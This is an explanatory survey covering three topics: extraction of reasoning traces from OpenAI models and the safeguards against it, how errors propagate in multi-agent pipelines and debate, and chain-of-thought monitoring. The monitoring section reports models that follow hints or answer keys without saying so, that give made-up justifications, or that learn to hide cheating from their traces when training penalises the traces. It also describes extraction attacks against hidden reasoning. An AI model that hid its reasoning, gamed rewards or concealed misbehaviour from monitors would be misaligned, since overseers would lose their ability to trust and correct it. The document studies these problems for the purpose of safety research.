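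The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), reports on OpenAI tests in which six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning, adjusting their approach as they went. They obtained reasoning from earlier in the conversation in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

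At these success rates for earlier reasoning, the July campaign's 16,000 prompts would have produced about 8,640 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI ran the test itself and changed both the model and the safeguards between the two measurements. The test measures only the theft of exact traces, not reconstruction from the summaries that GPT-6.2 Astra's customers still receive.

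OpenAI also ran an experiment to show that exact traces are worth protecting. A model of about Astra's level did programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model learned from the exact traces of this work, and another learned from the summaries. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives their percentage scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

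| Test | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | Largest | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | Largest | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on exact traces did clearly better when both students could write up to about 520,000 tokens. With a small token budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, probably because the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

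These results seem to contradict those of Javaheri and colleagues, who found no lasting advantage for full traces. The main difference is that OpenAI trained a student directly on the summaries, which Zhang and colleagues found to be a poor way to use them. OpenAI's students also worked on security instead of mathematics and had only light reinforcement learning. Training a third student on reconstructed traces would show whether hiding the exact traces still protects these skills. Without that test, OpenAI's experiment shows that exact traces are valuable but doesn't establish that summaries are safe to publish.

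### What customers and evaluators lose

The strictest protections make the models harder to use. If a customer's software shortens or edits an earlier part of the conversation, OpenAI now discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic introduced similar measures in October and says they reduced extraction on its own platform at least tenfold. It puts the rate of wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%, but still charges for blocked requests. OpenAI gives no figure for wrongly blocked requests.

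When developers hide traces, customers also lose sight of what their agents are doing. O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who sees it in time can stop the agent before it deletes something. A summary may not be enough to catch the problem. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists the planned steps for a vector problem but contains no calculation, so a customer could not have used it to find a mistake.

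Zhang and colleagues conclude that obscuring the reasoning makes models less transparent without preventing anyone from copying them. Hiding traces still has benefits, however. It protects passwords, personal data and dangerous details that the traces may contain and that the model rightly left out of its answer. It also makes copying slower and less exact, which may matter most for skills such as finding software vulnerabilities.

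Developers could instead restrict only the most dangerous subjects and look for copying across many requests. Javaheri and colleagues report that Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity questions stopped one attempt to copy those skills from Claude Fable 5. They also favour examining groups of related requests, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or a competitor. But existing systems that do this seem to find most copying campaigns only after they have happened.

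Developers have the least reason to hide traces from outside evaluators. Distillation takes many thousands of traces, while an evaluator can work under contract with far fewer, and the developer knows who has them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated how well the model can be monitored. That evaluation presumably required access to at least some of the model's reasoning.

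Ordinary customers are harder to accommodate, because if a company shows customers their own traces, anyone who wants to train a model on traces can collect them by opening enough accounts. The company could instead read the traces itself and warn customers when an agent seems to be misbehaving. Customers would then depend on a monitor that they can't inspect, run by the company that sells them the model.

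## Do errors grow or shrink when agents pass reasoning along or debate?

Errors can grow or shrink. In pipelines, where each agent builds on the text of the one before it, later agents remove some errors and make others harder to find. In debates, agents tend to move towards the majority's answer, and a plain vote among agents that haven't talked to each other usually works as well as debate or better.

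### What a handover leaves out

In the first section's example, agents bill a customer for 17 chairs at 24 euros each. Suppose the first agent isn't sure whether the price includes tax, assumes that it does, and passes on only the total of 408 euros. The agent that writes the invoice doesn't receive the source of the 24 (its provenance) or the first agent's doubts about it. The full trace might have contained both. But *LProp* (2026) points out that passing on more detail takes more compute, because it lengthens the next agent's input.

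*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's doubt is lost when it passes its work to another agent. The first agent may waver between two options, but its message records only the one it picked, so a near tie and a confident choice can look identical to the next agent. A tidy message also seems reliable, whether or not anyone has checked it. The next agent can look for problems itself, but it can't recover the first agent's doubts from the message.

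An obvious remedy is to attach a confidence score. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a signal of uncertainty made the next agent less overconfident with every model they tried. But you can't tell from a single number what the doubt is about, and *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the number can be passed on without its link to a particular claim. The invoice agent might learn that the total is "80% certain" and recheck the multiplication when the doubt was about something else.

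Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the first agent's internal activations instead. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this worked better than passing on a score or a written explanation. However, it requires access to the models' internals, and people couldn't easily read what one agent had sent the other.

### A simple model of a pipeline

Suppose that each agent spoils correct work with probability $p$ and corrects an error it inherits with probability $c$. If a share $e$ of the results that reach an agent are wrong, the share that leave it wrong is

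$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)p$$

The first term covers the inherited errors that the agent misses, and the second covers the correct results that it spoils.

As an illustration, let $p$ be 5% and $c$ be 10%, and start with no errors. After the first agent 5% of the results are wrong, after the second 9.25%, and after the third 12.9%. The share keeps rising towards the point where agents correct as many errors as they introduce:

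$$e^*=\frac{p}{p+c}=\frac{0.05}{0.15}\approx 33\%$$

The starting point doesn't affect this limit. Subtracting $e^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives

$$e'-e^*=(1-p-c)(e-e^*)$$

so with these numbers each agent closes 15% of the remaining distance. A pipeline that began with half its results wrong would improve towards 33%. The same agents can thus make good work worse and bad work better. If they could correct 45% of inherited errors instead of 10%, the limit would be 10%.

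Real agents don't have a fixed $p$ and $c$, because the effect of a message depends on how the next agent uses it. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate this effect separately for correct and incorrect senders, then used it to predict which agents in a finished run had made errors. On medical questions where the previous agent had been right, their model gave a wrong answer from the next agent a higher risk than a right one 68% to 88% of the time, depending on the size of the language model the agents used. Some errors come from agents that override a correct answer, and a system that tracks only inherited mistakes will miss them.

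### Errors that become harder to find

The simple model also assumes that an error stays equally easy to catch. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue that errors become harder to catch as agents build on them. Their four-agent pipeline writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a narrative, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each later agent gets only the previous agent's text, with no sources or confidence scores.

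Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output, most of them dollar amounts that they raised or lowered by 15% to 40%. In their example, Boeing's costs change from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer links the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer praises the reasoning.

GPT-4o, auditing without access to the sources, found 72.0% of the altered numbers in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the text with the correct figures found 91.9% in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the final report. Some of this decline may be harmless, because some of the errors may have disappeared before the final report. In a later experiment with a different model, about 40% of the altered numbers no longer appeared there.

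Singh and Pawar describe the process as a chain of four states. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. To measure the steps, they had a program check the numbers at each handover and pass corrections to the next agent. The first check missed 24.6% of the errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. Multiplying the three rates gives their prediction for the share of errors that survive:

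$$0.246\times0.483\times0.893\approx 10.6\%$$

In fact 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted, but their results suggest a more basic problem, which is that the checks tend to miss the same errors. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%, so an error that got past the first check almost always got past the others too. Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks miss errors independently, which makes a series of similar checks look much safer than it is.

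Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, and with a single check at the end, 58.4% did. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because no agent came after the final check to correct what it found. The checking program also needed reference values, which many real pipelines don't have. Still, it makes sense to check figures early, while a program can compare them directly with the source. But in a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent failed to use the corrected number.

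### Errors that seem to shrink

Agents that see more of the earlier work may do better. In *Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), two or three models took turns answering questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the evidence supported less well. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

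Jamshidi and colleagues model the score with the same kind of recurrence as above. Each agent carries over a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous score $h$ and adds a constant $\delta$:

$$h_i=\alpha h_{i-1}+\delta,\qquad h_\infty=\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1-p-c$ and $\delta=p$, this is the simple model again. The scores started above the limit and fell towards it.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 must have written first in every chain of the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second, and Llama 3 third. In other orders, chains that ended with Llama 3 finished at about 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it wrote first, compared with about 0.33 when it wrote last, so revising earlier answers also seems to help.

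Although the answers were better supported, their factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims and found that the next agent corrected 35.2% of them, brought another 19.4% closer to the facts, left 21.3% wrong and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and another 3.8% were true claims that it damaged or removed. An agent can therefore improve the score by leaving claims out. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain.

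### When a structured handover helps

At the other extreme, an agent may pass on almost nothing. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested teams of three agents on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing that answer, and a critic gives the final answer. In the simple version, each agent passes on only the question and a single answer letter. The structured version validates each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format, and the critic sees both earlier answers.

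With the structured version, three copies of Claude improved from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions. On logic questions, it made no difference for three copies of Claude or of GPT-4o.

Better handovers can't explain most of the programming gain. In the structured version, Claude answered 96% of the questions correctly as the planner, before any handover. On its own, with the ordinary prompt, it answered only 54% of the same questions correctly. The structured version's instructions or answer format probably made the difference.

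Teams with a strong planner and a weak critic provide better evidence for structured handovers. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 69.3%. With Gemini as planner and GPT-4o as critic, the team scored 71.7% in the simple version, so the critic must have overridden many correct answers. In the structured version, teams with the same planner and critic scored 98% to 99%. GPT-4o scored only 89% as planner in that version, which suggests that the record of earlier answers helped it keep Gemini's answers when it was the critic.

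The planner's error rate varied from 0.8% for Gemini on programming to 40.5% for GPT-4o on a set of exam questions. Later agents corrected many of the exam errors. When two more copies of GPT-4o followed the GPT-4o planner, 23% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 9% when Claude and Gemini followed it. On the logic questions, extra copies of the same model barely helped, probably because a copy fails for the same reasons as the original. GPT-4o's error rate stayed at 28.6% after two more copies had worked on the answer, and Gemini's fell only from 15.2% to 14.8%.

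### Predicting how far an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict the spread of an error from measurements of individual agents. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and had a model score how much each agent's input and output changed. For each agent $v$ they then fitted two matrices:

$$x_v^{\text{in}}=A_v f_v,\qquad x_v^{\text{out}}=M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

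Here $f_v$ collects the changes in everything sent to the agent, $A_v$ describes how these combine into a change in its input, and $M_v$ describes how much of that change reaches its output. Multiplying the matrices along the connections between agents gives a prediction for the whole system. For example, if there is one type of error and three agents in a row each pass on 80% of a change, about 51% of it would reach the end.

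The researchers tested this method, called REPA, with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate. REPA ranked the conditions by how strongly errors affected them, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the agents in between. REPA estimated the size of the changes only slightly better than the regression did, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating the risk of a particular one.

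Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents read the same false information, but by only 2 to 4 points when one agent did. If one agent has bad information, the others can outvote or correct it, but if all of them have it, they have nothing to compare it with. The same is true of several models that read the same trace and agree on its answer. Even the largest model lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the arrangement.

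### Debate or vote?

Du and colleagues introduced the best-known form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' responses, including their reasoning, and writes a new answer. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes the most common answer. Du and colleagues reported that debate did better than a single model on mathematics and factual questions.

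This procedure combines a debate with a vote. To separate the two, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted the votes before any debate. They used five copies of a model and seven tests covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, everyday knowledge and judgments about chatbot answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with debates run in Du and colleagues' form.

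| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote also took less compute, since each agent answered only once. Debate reduced accuracy most in arithmetic, where a vote among the Qwen agents was right 99% of the time. After two rounds of debate their accuracy was 76%, and after five it was 67%, well below the 81% of a single agent. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions, particularly when the agents played roles such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

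Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let $p$ now be the agent's belief in the correct answer, $A$ the sum of its weights, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, it can expect $np$ correct answers. Its expected belief after the round is then

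$$\mathbb{E}[p']=\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p$$

The expected belief doesn't change from one round to the next, a property called a martingale. For example, an agent whose weights add up to 10 and whose belief is 60% can expect three of five answers to be correct, which would keep its belief at (6 + 3)/15, or 60%. If four are correct, its belief rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%.

Voting improves accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if a debate first brings all five to the same answer, that answer is still right only 60% of the time, and a vote can no longer help. This may be why voting before a debate worked better than voting after it.

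The agents in this model count answers without judging arguments, a serious limitation because debate is supposed to work through argument. An agent that could recognise better reasoning would move towards the truth more often than away from it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether real models behave like the agents in Choi and colleagues' model. In Choi and colleagues' own experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly constant from round to round, as their model predicts.

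### Agents that give in

In other experiments, agents abandoned correct answers during debate. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents in the minority joined the majority in standard debate among copies of Qwen3-8B. Minority agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 22.5% of the time on school science questions and 51.4% of the time in competition mathematics. Those with a wrong answer switched to the right one more often, 65% to 79% of the time across four tests, so the agents weren't simply following the majority.

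In the same study, regulating the relationships between the debating agents reduced harmful switches to between 12.5% and 18.3%. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. On GSM8K word problems, where ordinary debate already reached 93.5%, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

Some agents that give in to the majority may change only their stated answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), an agent completes a statement that depends on an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Familia is in, and then sees other agents agree on a different answer. In three of four models, the activations of agents that gave in still represented their original intermediate fact, along with the one the others' answer depended on. The final consensus in a debate can therefore overstate how much the agents agree.

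Seeing its own first answer seems to help an agent resist conforming to the others. When the researchers hid or removed that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. Developers who shorten the record of a debate to save tokens could make conformity much worse without noticing.

An agent may change its answer because it conforms, because it has found a better argument, or because its answers vary between attempts. If debate mostly spread better arguments, it should reliably beat a single agent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites five studies from 2024 and 2025 in which debate doesn't consistently do so.

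### Debating in front of a judge

In another kind of debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

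Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in the same year, with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single model that may be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. The results of that comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information.

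These findings are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, because a vote combines the answers of equally informed agents, while a judge needs information from agents that know more. In this form of debate, debaters can't give in to the majority, because they have to defend an assigned answer, and verified quotations restore some of the provenance that handovers lose. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline also had to assess a persuasive text without seeing the sources, but it had no opponent to point out the false number and no quotation to check it against.

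### What makes a debate corrective

Debate improves on a vote only if something gives correct answers more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by locking in an agent's answer for the rest of the debate as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in an ordinary debate. A real system has no access to the correct answers, so they also tried using the majority's answer as a guide. That raised accuracy to about 75% or 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting alone.

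*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two conditions that a real system could meet. The first answers should be diverse, so that at least one is more likely to be right. Agents should also state how confident they are, so that others can give more weight to confident answers. This helps only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. In the example above, if the three correct answers counted double, the agent's belief would rise from 60% to 67%. If the wrong answers were the confident ones and counted double, it would fall to 53%.

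Agents could also learn to judge each other's arguments. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term to Choi and colleagues' model for each agent's own critique of the debate. If the critique gives more weight to the correct answer than the agent's current belief does, the belief drifts towards it. The proof assumes this condition holds, so it explains why training for debate could work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

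Evidence from outside the debate is probably the most dependable of these advantages, because it doesn't require agents to judge their own reliability. Agents can get it by running code, repeating a calculation or looking up a source. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each system and gave it retrieved documents, which raised average accuracy by 19 percentage points and token use by 16%. Agents should also start from different information where possible, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

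*Minority Sentinel* (2026) interprets Choi and colleagues' results to mean that the hard part is choosing the right answer when agents disagree. A developer could therefore start with a vote, which takes little compute, and treat a split as a sign that the question needs more work. If the agents can check something relevant to the disagreement, a debate may settle it correctly. Otherwise, more rounds are likely to produce agreement without making the answer more reliable.

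## What can a monitor learn from reasoning it cannot trust?

A monitor can learn a lot from what an untrusted model writes in its trace, but not much from what the model leaves out. If a model writes that it is following a leaked answer key, the monitor can act on that. If the trace doesn't mention the key, the model may still have followed it, and some kinds of training make such omissions more common.

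### Visible, faithful and useful

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates several properties that are easy to confuse. A visible trace can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. A faithful trace can still be too hard for a particular monitor to judge. And a monitor can detect a behaviour that researchers can't locate inside the network. One of the paper's experiments also raises the question of whether the monitor needs the trace at all or could do as well with the final answer.

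In that experiment, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a claim that an expert favoured a wrong option. When asked about Pope Urban II's remarks on Jerusalem, the model correctly chose the option about pilgrimage. It switched to an option about trade routes when the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor preferred that option.

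GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It saw the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the expert had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases. But the model had given the expert's answer in all 11 changed cases and the correct answer in the other 11, so a rule that looks only at the final answer also gets 22 out of 22. The contribution of the trace is the difference

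$$\Delta=\text{accuracy}(\text{trace and answer})-\text{accuracy}(\text{answer alone})$$

which is zero here. The traces did contain relevant information, since 73% of those in the selected set mentioned the expert. The test was just too easy to require it. A monitor in real use also wouldn't have the correct answer to compare with.

In the paper's other experiment, the monitor failed despite having plenty of information. The DeepSeek model analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

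In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions all stop at the same null character, so the flaw didn't exist, but the jury accepted the analysis. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.15 for the jury. The monitor was therefore the weak point. A developer who blamed unfaithful traces might spend months improving them without improving the monitoring.

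### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions on academic subjects:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again, with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
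3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Young scored the cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the traces in which it found none. The table gives the rates in per cent.

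| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags around the question contain the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got the answer from a database without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
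| All cases | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Models acknowledged breaking rules more readily than giving in to social pressure. With Sonnet as the judge, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted the rate.

The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrase search, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for R1 is 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about the database told the model to use the information. Because a faithfulness rate depends on the model, the hints and the judge, it can't be assumed to hold in a different situation.

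### What the answer leaves out

Hint tests can also show how much a monitor gains from reading the trace as well as the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (March 2026) took 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had followed a hint to a wrong answer, and searched the traces and answers for words related to the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
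| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63.1% of the time. A monitor that reads only answers could find a mention of the hint in about 33% of all cases, compared with 88% for one that also reads traces. The trace adds a great deal here, unlike in the test with the Stanford professor, because the monitor has to find out why the model chose an answer and doesn't know which answer is right.

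The traces probably disclose the hints less often than these figures suggest. The search counted words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily turn up in thousands of tokens of ordinary reasoning. For the hint about an earlier conversation, it found a mention in roughly 83% of cases, while Sonnet classified only 35.5% of the traces as relying on the hint. Some of the gap comes from Sonnet's stricter criterion, since a model can mention a hint without relying on it. The search may also miss a mention that used other words, so the 11.8% could be too high or too low.

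Leaving a hint out of the answer isn't always concealment. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, but many of those answers were a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its trace that A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and then answered "C" without explanation.

A few answers were actively misleading. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a good reason for option B, but the model chose the hinted option D and justified it with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. A customer who saw only that answer would have no reason to suspect a hint. Models also differ in how often they mention the hint only in the trace, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so the value of access to traces depends on the model.

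### Reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed

A trace can also mislead a monitor about when the model settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied this in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of a trace, they fed the model's intermediate activations directly into its output layer, a technique called the logit lens, and read off the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed to that answer if the probability was above 30%.

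Let $c_t$ be 1 if the model is committed after step $t$, and let $w_t$ be 1 if the trace has stated the answer by then. Both are 0 otherwise. For a trace with $T$ steps, the agreement is the share of steps at which the two match:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[c_t=w_t]$$

The average was 61.9%. The most common kind of mismatch made up 58.0% of those detected. In these cases, the model kept writing even though the step barely changed the probability of the answer, as might happen when it multiplies 17 by 24.

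Much of this extra text seems to contribute nothing to the answer. When Li, Yang and colleagues replaced it with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting a trace off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than doing so at a random step.

The measure of commitment is rough, since a model can count as committed while still giving most of the probability to other answers, but thresholds between 10% and 50% gave similar results. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model that settles early on a wrong answer.

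Agreement varied far more between tasks than between models. It reached 91.4% for a Llama model on a symbolic logic test and fell to 4.4% for a Qwen model on a planning test. It tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42), though that result depends heavily on the planning test.

A reader can't easily tell which steps mattered. Three language models that saw only the text largely agreed on what kind of mismatch each case showed, but they put 82% of the cases in a different category from the one the activations most often indicated. A monitor should therefore be careful about treating a trace as an explanation of the answer, but it can still use the trace as a warning, for example when a model writes that it has found the answer key.

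### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring mainly because a model can't do every task without writing out its reasoning. As the first section explained, a model has to use the trace when a task requires a long enough series of dependent steps. Puduppully and colleagues' small model failed most long word problems when it had no trace. If serious misbehaviour requires similarly long planning, the model will have to write down some of the plan.

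Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish traces that do part of the computation from traces that rationalise an answer the model has already reached. They argue that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for a monitor that checks a model while it works. A trace can omit many of the influences on a model and still reveal that the model plans to delete its logs.

The hint tests are weak evidence against Korbak and colleagues' argument, because copying an option from a leaked answer key takes almost no reasoning and the model can do it without writing it down. These tests mostly measure how likely a model is to write down steps it could have done silently.

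Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the difference inside a small Qwen model. They gave it requests for music playlists, some of them harmful or hateful, inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning, and tracked how strongly its activations pointed in a direction associated with unsafe requests. The flawed step shifted this signal for many steps in cases they called hard, but only slightly and briefly in easy ones. But they had defined hard cases as those where a flawed step changed the outcome, so some lasting effect on the activations was to be expected.

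Even when a model needs a trace to solve a problem, others may also be unable to follow it, because the model only has to write something it can use itself. In experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, some models reached right answers through false derivations on problems too long to solve reliably without a trace.

Direct measurements of current models are fairly encouraging. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. They also list reasons to expect this to get worse:

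- Developers penalise long traces to save tokens, which encourages models to leave things out.
- Training can put pressure on traces by accident.
- Larger models rely less on traces.
- New architectures may not use them at all.

The decline appears to have begun. According to *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), monitoring works substantially less well on OpenAI's Astra than on Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra can do more without a reasoning trace and has more control over what it writes in one. The post quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

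OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater capability, and says that neither direct pressure on the traces nor recurrent depth was responsible. Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times before writing a token. Even if OpenAI is right about Astra, recurrent depth weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a model that repeats its layers can carry out more steps that each depend on the last without writing anything.

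### What happens when training penalises the trace

If a monitor can spot cheating in a trace, a developer may be tempted to penalise the model for it during training. OpenAI tried this, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Light pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much pressure, the agents still cheated often but hid their intentions in the trace. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to avoid training against traces and accept somewhat worse behaviour to keep them useful for monitoring, which they call a monitorability tax.

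Google did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

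| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the traces | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the trace didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% drop would look like progress to anyone who read only the traces, even if the model were cheating more. As a rough calculation, suppose that cheating rose by the same 26% as the features associated with it. For every 100 cases at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Cases not mentioned in the trace would rise from 11 to about 46 ($126\times0.364$), while mentioned cases would fall only from 89 to about 80. Most of the increase in unmentioned cases would therefore come from additional cheating, not from the fall in mentioned cases.

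In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the traces, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's conclusion that the penalty had stopped the model from mentioning it. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has made comparable mistakes more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

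It is unclear how much harm these errors did. They affected computer use, office tasks and some science problems, where one commenter argues that the reward would have depended only on whether the model completed the task. Others reply that a reward model may well mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic exposed 7.8% of traces when it trained Opus 4.7 and far fewer when it trained Opus 4.8, but the reduction made no significant difference on monitorability tests taken from Guan and colleagues' work.

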